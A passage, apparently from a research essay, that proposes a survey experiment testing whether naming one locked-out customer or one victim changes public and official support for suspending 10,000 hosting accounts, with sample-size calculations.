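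Studies of AI policy have concentrated on questions other than who would lose service. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once, so that researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice. Its paired proposals differ in whether the aim is safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms write the rules, and whether the rules are national or international, but not in who would lose service.

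A direct test could use the hosting case. Everyone would read that suspending 10,000 accounts will lock out 300 legitimate customers for a week and spare about 500 people the same loss. Researchers would then vary two things separately, which makes four versions:

| | People spared are only counted | One victim of the agents is named |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers are only counted** | Numbers only | Numbers and a victim's story |
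| **One customer is named** | Numbers and a customer's story | Numbers and both stories |

Nobody can name a person the suspension will protect, so the named victim would be someone whose files the agents destroyed last week. The two stories should be equally long and describe the same loss. Researchers should write several versions of each and assign them at random, in case one person is especially likable. Every version should describe the lockout in the same words, because people judge harm less severely when it seems to be a side effect.

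Participants would rate their support on a scale and then say yes or no. For a two-sided test, each group needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people, where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With a d of 0.10, that is about 1,570 people per group, or 6,280 across the four groups. Because a yes-or-no answer carries less information than a rating, detecting the fall from 60% to 56% would take about 2,500 people per group.

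Researchers can also combine groups, comparing everyone who read about a named customer with everyone who did not. That puts 3,140 people on each side, enough to detect a d of 0.07. If researchers found no difference at all, they could rule out a fall of more than about two points. Testing whether the victim's story cancels the effect of the customer's is harder because it means comparing two differences, and researchers could reliably detect that interaction only if it were 0.14 or larger. Testing for an r of .002 would take nearly a million people per group, but an effect that small would not matter to anyone deciding on a shutdown.

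The design has one large gap, which is that every participant sees both numbers, while most newspaper readers would not. A fifth group of 1,570 could read the story and learn of the suspension without seeing either number.

Researchers can't realistically recruit thousands of security managers or officials. About 500, roughly the number of legislators whom Niederdeppe and colleagues surveyed, would be enough to detect a d of 0.25 between two groups, a fall in support from 60% to 50%. Researchers could use that sample for the most important comparison, between a memo with the numbers alone and the same memo with one customer's complaint attached. They could also ask participants what they would do the next morning, including whether they would restore one account or all 10,000.
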